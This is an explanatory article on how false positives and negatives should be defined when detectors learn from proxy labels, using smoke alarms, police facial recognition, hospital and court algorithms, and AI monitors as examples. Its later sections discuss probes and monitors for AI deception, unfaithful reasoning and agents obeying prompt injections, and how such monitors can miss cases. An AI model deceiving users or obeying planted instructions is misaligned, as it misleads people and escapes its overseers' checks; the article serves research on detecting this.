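# How to define false positives and false negatives for detectors trained on proxy labels

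## Detectors, proxy labels and the basic error rates

A false positive is an alert from a detector when the thing its users want to find is absent. A false negative is a failure to alert when that thing is present. Both terms are standard in medicine, engineering, policing and artificial intelligence (AI), but they are harder to apply when a detector responds to something other than what its users want to find.

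When a household smoke alarm sounds for burnt toast, it is correct as a smoke detector but wrong as a fire detector, because there is smoke but no dangerous fire. A householder may care only whether anyone needs to act. By that standard, the alarm is wrong if the toast has already popped up, but correct if the lever has jammed and the bread is still heating, because somebody has to pull the plug even though nothing is on fire yet.

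Fire researchers treat such alarms as a safety problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cooked bacon, toast and grilled cheese in a laboratory kitchen to see what would set off the ceiling alarms, and described the tests in *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires* (2024). Amy Mensch, who led the work, explained the difficulty by saying that "cooking is almost a fire". She also pointed to studies in which people with repeated nuisance alarms tended to disable the device, which may then be silent during a real fire.

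### Target, label and threshold

The target is the phenomenon people want to detect, such as a dangerous fire. A proxy label is the recorded signal that developers use in place of the target when they train a detector. An ordinary smoke alarm is not trained on examples, but it similarly uses smoke as a proxy for fire, and gunshot detection uses the sound of a shot as a proxy for a shooting. Software detectors usually learn from a large set of labeled past cases, and a detector trained on proxy labels learns to find the proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of algorithms that support human decisions, notes that the labels in deployed systems are often imperfect stand-ins for the outcomes that experts care about. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) gives the example of school models that predict pupils' test scores as a proxy for what the pupils have learned.

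Scoring a detector also requires a reference label for each case, which is the verdict the detector's output is compared with. The reference label may be the proxy label itself, a reviewer's judgement or a better measurement. For example, UL 217, the American manufacturing standard for smoke alarms, has since 2024 included a test in which a laboratory broils two hamburger patties ten feet from the alarm, and the alarm passes if it stays silent. The standard sets the reference label for this test in advance as "no fire", regardless of how much smoke the hamburgers give off.

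Most detectors compute a score for each case and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alerts. The panel behind UL 217 wanted alarms that respond better to both smouldering and flaming fires, but worried that they would become too sensitive, so it added the hamburger test to guard against this. In 2016 NIST had tested 45 older alarms, and none could meet the new standard. In the later kitchen tests, the new alarms sounded for cooking about as often as the old ones. NIST considered this a success because the alarms had become more sensitive to fire without producing more nuisance alarms, although the toast problem had not improved.

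A monitor is a detector that checks an AI system's outputs, reasoning, actions or activations for unwanted behaviour. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe's score passes the threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing its answer.

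### Why developers settle for a proxy

Some detectors target properties that nobody can observe directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A label of "deceptive" is therefore a claim about the AI system's beliefs and goals. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have to record something visible instead, such as a false answer in a scenario that encourages deceit.

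People may also disagree about what the target includes. If a developer tells a language model to play a deceptive character and the model deceives, it may be attempting deception or following an instruction inside a fiction. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear which description is right. More data would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is partly about the definition.

The shortage of positive examples is a more practical obstacle. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, want probes for a future in which AI models produce thousands of examples of good behaviour and perhaps one to three verified examples of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its users do not share. They tested their methods on spam email and an honesty benchmark, and they caution that success with spam does not guarantee success with complex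 misalignment. They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of positive examples improved the probes, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made them worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated spam, which was then a poor proxy for real spam.

In other cases, the target can't be observed until after the detector has run. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and an attacker can plant an instruction in the material that a tool returns. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied a monitor that reads the agent's activations just after the agent has taken in such material, before anyone can know whether it will obey the instruction. The labels came from ten sampled attempts at each task in a test environment. Gao states explicitly that these attempts are not an estimate of what happens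 when an agent runs once in ordinary use.

Cost is the remaining reason. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model check every conversation could double the expense if that model is about as capable as the one it checks. A probe costs far less because the activations already exist. The group prefers to let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total in one configuration, to the second model. Cost also affects the labels. They labeled whole datasets as either attacks or harmless, and the harmless data included user traffic and synthetic prompts prepared for unrelated purposes.

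### Four outcomes and six rates

Once someone has fixed the target and obtained reference labels, every case falls into one of four cells. Suppose that a household keeps a record of its kitchen for 1,000 days. Fires break out on 10 of them, and the alarm sounds on 9 of those 10. It also sounds on 40 days of burnt toast. With fire as the target, the counts are these:

| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
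| Alarm | 9 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) | 49 |
| No alarm | 1 false negative (FN) | 950 true negatives (TN) | 951 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these numbers, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Rate | Formula | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 9/10 = 90% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 1/10 = 10% |
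| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 950/990 = 96% |
| False positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | 40/990 = 4% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 9/49 = 18% |
| False alert share | FP / (TP + FP) | 40/49 = 82% |

The rates come in pairs that add up to one. Recall and the false negative rate are fractions of the days with a fire, specificity and the false positive rate are fractions of the days without one, and precision and the false alert share are fractions of the days with an alarm. The false positive rate, 4%, is useful to a householder who wants to know how often a day without fire will bring an alarm, while the false alert share, 82%, is useful to one who hears an alarm and wants to know whether to believe it. Both figures are based on the same 40 false alarms. If the household had chosen smoke as its target, all 40 would have been correct and both figures would be zero.

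### Two figures under one name

In public disputes, people call both the 4% and the 82% the "false positive rate", or something close to it. One example is the argument in Britain over live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist and alert officers to a match. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, counted 175 matches by London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and May 2023, of which 150, or about 85%, were false. The police quoted 1 in 6,000, or 0.017%, because they divided the false matches by all the faces scanned. At one deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one, a rate of 0.081% by the police method and 87.5% by the campaigners'.

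The police method has official backing in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which defines a "false alert rate" as false alerts divided by everyone who passes the cameras, and recommends keeping it at 0.1% or less. This is the false positive rate in the table above, except that the denominator also includes the few watchlisted people who pass. It is the relevant figure for a passer-by judging the risk of a mistaken alert. Big Brother Watch objects that the figure takes no account of true matches and could look excellent even if every match were wrong. This is true of any false positive rate, so an officer deciding whether to stop the person on the screen needs the false alert share instead.

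The vocabulary is still inconsistent. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, from 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. The regional news site South West Londoner wrote that the "rate of false alerts" had fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, but these figures appear to be shares of alerts. An earlier article, Tom's Hardware's *UK Police's Facial Recognition Systems Are Wrong Up To 98%*, discussed its headline figure under the heading "AI And False Positive Rates", although the figure is not the share of innocent passers-by who were flagged.

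A trial at London railway stations shows how far the false positive rate can differ from the false alert share. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. The false positive rate is about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the false alert share is 100%. The Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to a year of deployments at that rate. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the rail trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces without any arrest that came directly from the technology.

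Neither side's percentage includes the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Misses, unlike false alerts, usually leave no record, so the College of Policing requires a separate test to measure recall. A force puts known people, such as its own officers or staff, on a test watchlist, has them walk past the cameras, and counts how many of their passes set off an alert.

Even if the parties agreed on a denominator, they would still have to agree on the target. The watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions as well as wanted suspects, so an alert can identify the right person without leading to an arrest. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Those alerts may be true positives if the target is anyone on the watchlist, but not by her standard,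 which counts only people wanted for arrest.

### Base rate

The base rate is how common the target is among the cases examined, and it largely determines how far the false alert share differs from the false positive rate. In the kitchen example, fires break out on 10 days in 1,000, so the base rate is 1%. If fires broke out on 100 days in 1,000 and the alarm kept its recall of 90% and false positive rate of 4%, the false alert share would drop from 82% to about 29%. With only one fire in 1,000 days, it would rise to about 98%. The base rate therefore matters when developers test a detector on an artificial mix of cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim scored their probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and reported measures that do not depend on the mix, including recall at a false positive rate of 1%. If someone tested the kitchen alarm on a balanced set and reported the false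 alert share, it would be about 4%, which would badly mislead a household that has a fire on one day in a hundred.

### AUROC

Because all of these rates change with the threshold, researchers often summarise a detector with a number that doesn't depend on one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC averages over all such pairs, but an operator works at one threshold, usually a strict one. Suppose 8% of the negatives score above every positive and the other 92% score below every positive. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only 5% of the negatives catches no positives. Gao reports a similar case, in which a monitor of AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38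 cases that contained an unsafe action, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the AUROC ranked single attempts while the threshold applied to groups of ten. Gao also considers 38 cases too few for a firm result, having set a minimum of 40 beforehand. Still, the example shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee few errors in use.

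## Stating the target and how the label departs from it

Measuring a detector's errors should begin with writing down the target in one sentence. For the kitchen alarm, "fire" is too vague, because people will disagree about whether it includes a pan of oil that smokes without catching fire. "A fire in the kitchen that would injure someone or damage the house if nobody stepped in" is more useful. This definition leaves out smoke on purpose, because smoke is what the alarm measures. If the target were "smoke from a dangerous fire", missing a dangerous fire that burns without much smoke would not count as a false negative.

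The next step is to list borderline cases and rule on each one. A flambéed dessert is on fire but harmless while the cook is watching, so it doesn't count. The jammed toaster is harder to decide. Either ruling is defensible as long as the household writes it down and applies it to every jammed toaster.

The rulings have to be made before anyone sees the detector's scores. A householder who knows that the alarm sounded for a smoking pan may be tempted to call the pan a near-fire and count the alarm as correct, which removes a false positive from the record. If the alarm had stayed silent, the same householder would probably have forgotten the pan, and a false negative would have gone unrecorded.

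The statement should also specify who decides, the time window, and what counts as one case. A householder in the kitchen and an investigator who arrives the next day may reach different verdicts. If a fire breaks out twenty minutes after the alarm, the time window determines whether the alarm was an early warning or a false positive. If the alarm sounds three times over one slice of toast, counting each sounding gives three false positives, while counting by day gives one.

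### From target to detector

Developers turn the target into something measurable, find a record that roughly matches, collect cases for which the record exists, and train on those. For two kinds of algorithm in American hospitals and courts, the chain looks like this:

| Stage | Choosing patients for extra care | Deciding whom to release before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Patients who would gain most from extra care | People who would endanger the public if released |
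| Measurable definition | Need for care in the coming year | A new offence within a set period |
| Recorded label | Cost of care | A new arrest |
| Training sample | Patients with insurance records | People whom judges released in the past |
| What the detector learns | Patterns that go with high spending | Patterns that go with arrest |

Each link can fail separately. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, describe the step from target to definition in the hospital case. Finding the patients who would gain most from extra care is a causal question, because it requires comparing how each would fare with and without that care. Health systems avoid the question by assuming that the neediest patients gain most. If some patients are too ill for better-coordinated care to help them, the definition differs from the target even if need is measured accurately.

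The label often departs from the definition because people kept the record for another purpose. Hospitals track costs to get paid, and police forces log arrests to document their own actions. The sample can then be unrepresentative if the record exists only for some kinds of case, or if the cases come from a setting unlike the one where the detector will run. Finally, the detector learns whatever predicts the label in that sample, including accidents of how the sample was assembled. The probes that Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on large amounts of generated spam apparently failed in this way, by fitting the spam's style.

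### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as medical need or the toxicity of a comment. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is meant to measure, and it is reliable if it gives consistent results. The cost of a patient's care is a reliable measure because two clerks who add up the bills will reach the same total, but it may still be a poor measure of how ill the patient is.

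Luke Guerdan and colleagues build on this distinction in *Ground(less) Truth*. They divide the development of a predictive algorithm into a measurement step, which turns available records into an estimate of the target, and a prediction step, in which a model learns to predict that estimate. Developers can use held-out data to check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because the target is missing from that data too. A high AUROC against the proxy label therefore shows only that the prediction step worked. Every such algorithm includes a measurement step, even if its developers never wrote one down. Several of the published methods that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed assume that the proxy and the target are equal.

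Developers can look for weaknesses in the measurement step with a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues named the Oracle Test. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. For example, a perfect forecast of next year's hospital bills would still rank a sick patient who can't get to a doctor below a healthier one who can. A better model would not fix this, so the fault must lie in the label.

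A more empirical check is to train a model on one proxy and test it against others. Child welfare agencies, for example, may record confirmed abuse, repeat referrals, foster care placements and hospital visits. If a model trained on repeat referrals also predicts the other outcomes, that is some evidence that referrals reflect harm to children. The evidence is weaker if the proxies share a source of error. If authorities watch a family closely, they may record several of these outcomes more often, whether or not the children are in greater danger.

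### Five ways a proxy label can mislead

*Ground(less) Truth* identifies five sources of what it calls target variable bias, meaning systematic differences between the target and the label.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | Managers' reviews stand in for job performance |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | Tutoring saves a pupil who would have failed |
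| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts cannot observe re-arrest among people they kept in jail |
| Selection bias | Features of the cases influenced past decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented | Judges denied bail to some groups more often |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acts on a worrying phone call that the model never receives |

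Measurement error can affect any proxy label. The other four arise only when a decision affects the outcome, so they do not arise in labeling photographs of food, where the label has no effect on what is in the picture. The framework covers algorithms that help people make decisions, but not generative models or sequences of decisions over time.

Some of the same problems still affect ordinary detectors. If the smoke alarm sounds for the jammed toaster and somebody pulls the plug, no fire follows, so a household that records only actual fires will count a useful alarm as a false positive. The detector therefore looks less accurate when people respond well to its alerts. Guerdan and colleagues cite a related finding by Coston and colleagues, who showed that models trained on observed outcomes underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help. To avoid the problem,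 a label has to record what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe directly.

### Random and systematic label errors

Labels contain mistakes even when the definition is sound, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are related to the features of the case. Suppose that a labeler wrongly marks 5% of negatives as positive and misses 20% of positives, whatever the case looks like. If *p* is the true chance that a case with certain features is positive, the chance that it carries a positive label is

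0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 0.80 × *p* = 0.05 + 0.75*p*

A case with a true chance of 60% will be labeled positive 50% of the time, and one with a true chance of 20% will be labeled positive 20% of the time. The order of the cases is unchanged, so a detector with enough training data can still learn to rank them correctly, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a similar result for numerical labels. If the label equals the target plus an error that is independent of the features, the best prediction of the label is the best prediction of the target plus a constant.

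Now suppose the label's errors depend on the features. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 200 are seriously ill. The label identifies 80% of the ill patients in the first group and 50% in the second, giving 160 and 100 positive labels. A detector that can tell the groups apart will estimate that risk is 60% higher in the first group, although the illness rate is the same in both. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

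Even random label errors weaken the pattern the detector learns, so it needs more examples. They also shift its scores, so a threshold chosen on the noisy labels may be wrong for the target. When the same labels serve as the reference, the errors distort the measured error rates too.

Human labelers' mistakes usually have several causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a human label into three parts that add together: the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the labeler, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. In its examples, people judge whether claims are true. Two labelers may both have trouble with an ambiguous claim about coffee and depression. Someone without medical training may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, and a tired labeler may judge a claim about Venus differently on different days.

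The split helps in deciding whether to pay for more labelers. Averaging over repeated judgements reduces the effect of fatigue, and averaging over varied labelers reduces the effect of individual habits. Neither helps if the item misleads nearly everyone. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks, such as judging hate speech, in which labelers may disagree because they have different defensible standards. A majority vote then picks one definition of the target, a choice the developer should have made beforehand.

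### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

The hospital algorithm is a well-documented case of systematic label error. It is a commercial product, and by industry estimates, algorithms of its type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether their own patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles should join.

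The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict costs in the next. The researchers compared its scores with the patients' later health, which they took from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. But the scores showed no such racial bias as predictions of cost.

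The averages for the whole sample suggest why. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which leads to less spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. When a sicker patient costs less, a lower score is correct by the cost label, but the patient is a false negative if the target is need.

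The study estimates that removing the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures only make sense as the share of selected patients who are Black, though the phrase could also mean the share of Black patients who get help. The second reading doesn't fit because 46.5% of the Black patients' records would be more than 5,500, and the top 3% of the sample is only about 3,000 yearly records.

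The researchers then tried other labels. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the American health-policy foundation NIHCM, they judged each one by how much it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues credit the study with showing that a more direct measure of need makes selection more accurate and more equal.

Even a better proxy can differ from the target. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, warn that removing racial bias from one measure of health does not guarantee its removal from others. Using data released by Obermeyer's group, they built a cost-based score and adjusted it so that patients who differed only in race received the same result. This narrowed the racial gap in chronic conditions only slightly. The gap narrowed much more when they instead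 predicted health itself, treated as a hidden quantity that influences several proxies, including cost and chronic conditions.

The method assumes that the proxies are independent among patients with the same true health. This is questionable here, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have both lower bills and fewer recorded diagnoses. Even the count of chronic conditions may understate need among people with poor access to care.

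Zanger-Tishler and colleagues changed the model's inputs instead of its label. They trained two models to predict cost from a synthetic version of the same data. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They scored both on finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients, and selected more Black patients, at every programme size. The extra inputs had made the larger model better at predicting spending but worse at predicting need.

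### Re-arrest as a stand-in for re-offending

American courts use similar algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers usually train them on re-arrest, since nobody has a complete record of offences. Some offences never lead to an arrest, and the chance of arrest depends partly on where the police are. Research in Seattle, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite, found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did.

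This can make a feature predict the label and the target in opposite directions. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are also more likely to be arrested again. A model given the neighbourhood as an input will predict re-arrest more accurately but may predict re-offending less accurately.

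It is hard to establish whether this happens in practice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from one large US county and compared models with and without location. The data included real re-arrests, but the researchers had to simulate the offences. Leaving out location improved predictions of offending under some assumptions about how neighbourhood affects crime and worsened them under others. The arrest data cannot show which assumptions are correct, and neither can better predictions of re-arrest, which are what a developer can most easily measure.

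### What researchers ask of deception detectors

Researchers who work on AI deception have begun to treat these questions as a matter of good practice. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought together about 25 of them in San Francisco on 13 February 2026 and asked them to vote on principles for evaluating deception detectors. Its staff reported the results in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). Five principles emerged as "must-haves":

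- Establish the ground truth: explain how anyone knows whether the model is lying.
- Document the assumptions that would break the method if they stopped holding.
- Evaluate how well the method transfers to data unlike its training data.
- Specify the target phenomenon, such as deceptive intent or statements that the model knows are false.
- Specify the kinds of input on which the researchers tested the method.

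Support for establishing ground truth and documenting assumptions was nearly unanimous. On transfer, 12 participants voted "must-have" and 3 "nice-to-have". The group also thought researchers should explain what their method measures and where it is an imperfect proxy, but made this a "nice-to-have" because it is so difficult. Under these rules, researchers could name their target without explaining how their label departs from it. The health-care study suggests that this is too lenient, since the hospital algorithm already had a stated target and the problem was the gap between that target and cost.

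The participants disagreed on whether researchers must state their intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven called this a must-have, five called it a nice-to-have, and two rejected both labels. Several thought it overlapped with specifying the target, because a clear target and use may already determine the right balance. One participant suggested requiring it for deployed detectors but not for research papers.

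The objection about overlap is only partly right. A target statement determines which alerts are errors, but not how serious each error is. Two households can agree on what a dangerous fire is and still want different alarms if one includes somebody who needs a long time to get out. A full description of the use would cover this, and a research paper may not be about a particular use. But if a detector is already in operation, somebody has chosen a threshold, and therefore a balance between false positives and false negatives, so there is little reason not to state that balance.

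### Narrow and broad targets

A narrow target is usually closer to the harm people fear, but it is harder to label. For strategic deception, Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Lying in general is a broader target and offers more cases, but many may be of little concern. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop faced the same trade-off when they ranked possible tests. Transcripts in which a model simply follows an instruction to deceive are easy to produce, but participants gave them low marks because they considered them too easy as tests or too far from realistic deception.

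Broadening the target can also move precision and recall in opposite directions. In the earlier kitchen example, the alarm sounded on 9 of 10 days with a fire and on 40 days of burnt toast. Suppose the household changes its target from dangerous fires to anything that requires someone to act. On 5 of the 40 toast days the toaster's lever had jammed, so those alarms now count as correct, and precision rises from 18% to 29%. But on 20 days when the alarm didn't sound, somebody had left a gas hob burning with nothing on it. Those days now count as misses, and recall falls from 90% to 40% (14 of 35).

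A household that cannot choose between the two targets can record what happened each day (a fire, a jammed toaster, burnt toast, gas left on) instead of just "correct" or "false". It can then calculate the rates for both targets from one log. The log has to include days when the alarm stayed silent, because a review of alarms alone would have missed the gas.

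## Counting errors against the label and against the target

If a log records both the target and the proxy label for every case, the same alerts give two sets of error rates, one against each. The two sets can differ widely. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of conversations between a language model and its users, and wants to find those in which the model deliberately misled someone. It trains a detector on a proxy label that records whether the model's answer contained a false statement.

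Many false statements are honest mistakes, and a model can also mislead people without any false statement, by leaving something out. In practice the company would have to estimate how often each of these happens, but suppose that its reviewers know the truth about every transcript. Each transcript then falls into one of eight cells:

| Target | Label | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
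| Deception | False statement | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Deception | No false statement | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| No deception | False statement | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| No deception | No false statement | 90 | 9,360 | 9,450 |
| Total | | 510 | 9,490 | 10,000 |

The company scores the detector against the label by adding up the rows with a false statement, and against the target by adding up the rows with deception. In each case, it ignores the other column.

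| Rate | By the label | By the target |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 415/500 = 83% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 85/500 = 17% | 60/200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 95/9,500 = 1.0% | 370/9,800 = 3.8% |
| Precision | 415/510 = 81% | 140/510 = 27% |
| False alert share | 95/510 = 19% | 370/510 = 73% |

About four in five alerts are correct when judged against the label, but nearly three in four are false when judged against the target. Most of the gap comes from the 280 honest mistakes that the detector flagged. Each of these answers contained a false statement, so they are true positives by the label, but they are false positives by the target.

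Five alerts are false positives by the label, but they caught deception by omission, which the company wants to detect. Similarly, the detector was right to ignore 70 honest mistakes, although they are false negatives by the label.

Scoring by the label can therefore penalise a better detector. Suppose a rival flags exactly the 200 deceptive transcripts. By the label, its recall is 30% (150 of 500) and its precision is 75% (150 of 200), so a company that compared the two detectors this way would keep the worse one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers cannot show that a new test is more accurate than the imperfect reference test they compare it with. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* suggest that the distortion is often small when researchers compare two tests, but it was strong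 when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. This is likely when only one of two detectors was trained on the label.

### Splitting the false positive rate

Honest mistakes are the look-alike negatives in this example, meaning cases that carry the proxy label or resemble it but lack the target. Their effect on the false positive rate depends on how common they are and how often the detector flags them:

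false positive rate by the target = *w* × *A*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *A*₀

Here *w* is the share of target-absent cases that carry the label, *A*₁ is the share of these labeled cases that the detector flags, and *A*₀ is the share it flags among cases with neither target nor label. In the example, *w* is 350/9,800, or 3.6%, *A*₁ is 80% and *A*₀ is 0.95%. The weighted sum gives a false positive rate of 2.9% + 0.9% = 3.8%. Honest mistakes produce about three quarters of that rate, although they make up less than 4% of the transcripts without deception.

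The formula also shows how the mix of cases affects these figures. Suppose the model's honest mistakes double from 350 to 700, while the total number of transcripts without deception stays at 9,800 and the detector flags each kind of transcript as often as before. Measured against the target, the false positive rate rises from 3.8% to 6.6% and precision falls from 27% to 18%. Measured against the label, the false positive rate stays at 1.0% and precision rises from 81% to 88%, so a company that tracked only the label-based figures would conclude that its detector had improved.

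The weight *w* is the label's own false positive rate, measured against the target. The label also has a false negative rate, which is 50/200, or 25%, in the example. For the hospital algorithm that used cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* estimates that the cost label had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 38%.

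Among patients already in the extra-care programme, the label's false positive rate was 64% and its false negative rate was 13%. This may be because closer supervision raises the bills of people whose need is modest. Acting on a detector's output can therefore change the label's error rates, so a hospital that measured them before the programme began would have to measure them again.

### Inherited errors and errors of learning

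The detector in the example made 430 errors when judged against the target. Of these, 325 were inherited errors, where the detector matched a wrong label. It flagged 280 honest mistakes and missed 45 cases of deception by omission. The other 105 were errors of learning, where the label was right and the detector was wrong. It flagged 90 transcripts that had neither deception nor a false statement, and it missed 15 lies.

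Developers can reduce errors of learning with more training data, more informative inputs or a better model. These changes do little to reduce inherited errors and can add to them. A detector that had learned the label perfectly would flag all 350 honest mistakes, including the 70 that the present one does not flag. Measured against the target, false positives would fall only from 370 to 350, and precision would rise from 27% to 30%.

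Fixing inherited errors requires better labels. If the company relabeled its training data so that the detector treated honest mistakes like other harmless transcripts, alerts on those mistakes would fall from 280 to about 3. Precision measured against the target would then be about 60%, even if the detector made as many errors of learning as before. When recording the target for every case costs too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording it for a small subset. Even a subset too small for training can show which inputs help predict the target.

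The balance between errors of learning and inherited errors varies. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) checked the mistakes of a model called Laya against a second, independent labeler. On 89% of the mistakes, both labelers gave the same answer and Laya gave a different one, which suggests that errors of learning dominated. However, this kind of check can miss inherited errors. In the invented example, two fact-checkers could agree on every false statement without either recording whether the model meant to deceive.

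A label can be easy to learn without being close to the target. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) looked for written reasoning that misrepresents how a language model reached its answer. Examples that researchers obtained by instructing models to reason this way were the easiest to detect, with significant results in all seven models tested, but detectors trained on them did not transfer to either of two kinds of annotated case. The only detectors that transferred were trained on messier examples, obtained by giving models hints, and they did so only for some models and sources. A developer who chose training data by how well detectors scored on more examples of the same kind would have picked the worse proxy.

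### How little agreement with the label proves

Developers often report accuracy, the share of cases on which the detector and the reference label agree. If the reference label is sometimes wrong, this figure only bounds the true accuracy.

Let *a* be the share of cases on which the detector and the label agree, and *l* the share on which the label is right. With yes-or-no verdicts, a detector is right if it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one. Let *x* be the share of cases on which it disagrees with a wrong label. The label is wrong on 1 − *l* of all cases, so the detector agrees with a wrong label on 1 − *l* − *x* of them. The rest of its agreement, *a* − (1 − *l* − *x*), must be with correct labels. Adding *x* gives

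true accuracy = *a* + *l* − 1 + 2*x*

The value of *x* cannot exceed the share of disagreements, 1 − *a*, or the share of wrong labels, 1 − *l*. It also can't be less than zero or less than 1 − *a* − *l*, since otherwise the shares would not add up. Putting these limits into the equation shows that

|*a* + *l* − 1| ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *l*|

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the label is correct in 90% of cases and the detector agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The detector's true accuracy could be 100%, if it disagrees with the label only where the label is wrong. It could also be 80%, if it repeats all the label's mistakes and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of cases.

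An analyst could remove the uncertainty by assuming that the detector's errors are independent of the label's. In this example, the true accuracy would then be 100%, the top of the range, because any independent errors by the detector would have lowered its agreement with the label below 90%. Resnick and colleagues warn against relying on independence, since a classifier may use different features from the people who labeled the data, or process them differently. For a detector trained on the label, the main worry is that it has learned the label's mistakes, which would move its true accuracy towards the bottom of the range.

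A detector's rate of agreement with the label and the label's accuracy are sometimes enough to rule out independent errors. If the label is right more often than wrong both when the target is present and when it is absent, a detector whose errors are independent of the label's cannot agree with the label more often than the label is right. In the 10,000 transcripts, the detector agrees with the label on 98.2%, but the label is right on only 96%, so the detector must share some of the label's errors, even if we don't have the eight-cell table. The detector's true accuracy is 95.7%, within the possible range of 94.2% to 97.8%.

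Accuracy is a weak measure when the target is rare, so the narrowness of that range is little reassurance. Measured against the target, a detector that never raised an alert would be right on 98% of the transcripts. It would be more accurate than the real detector but would find no deception.

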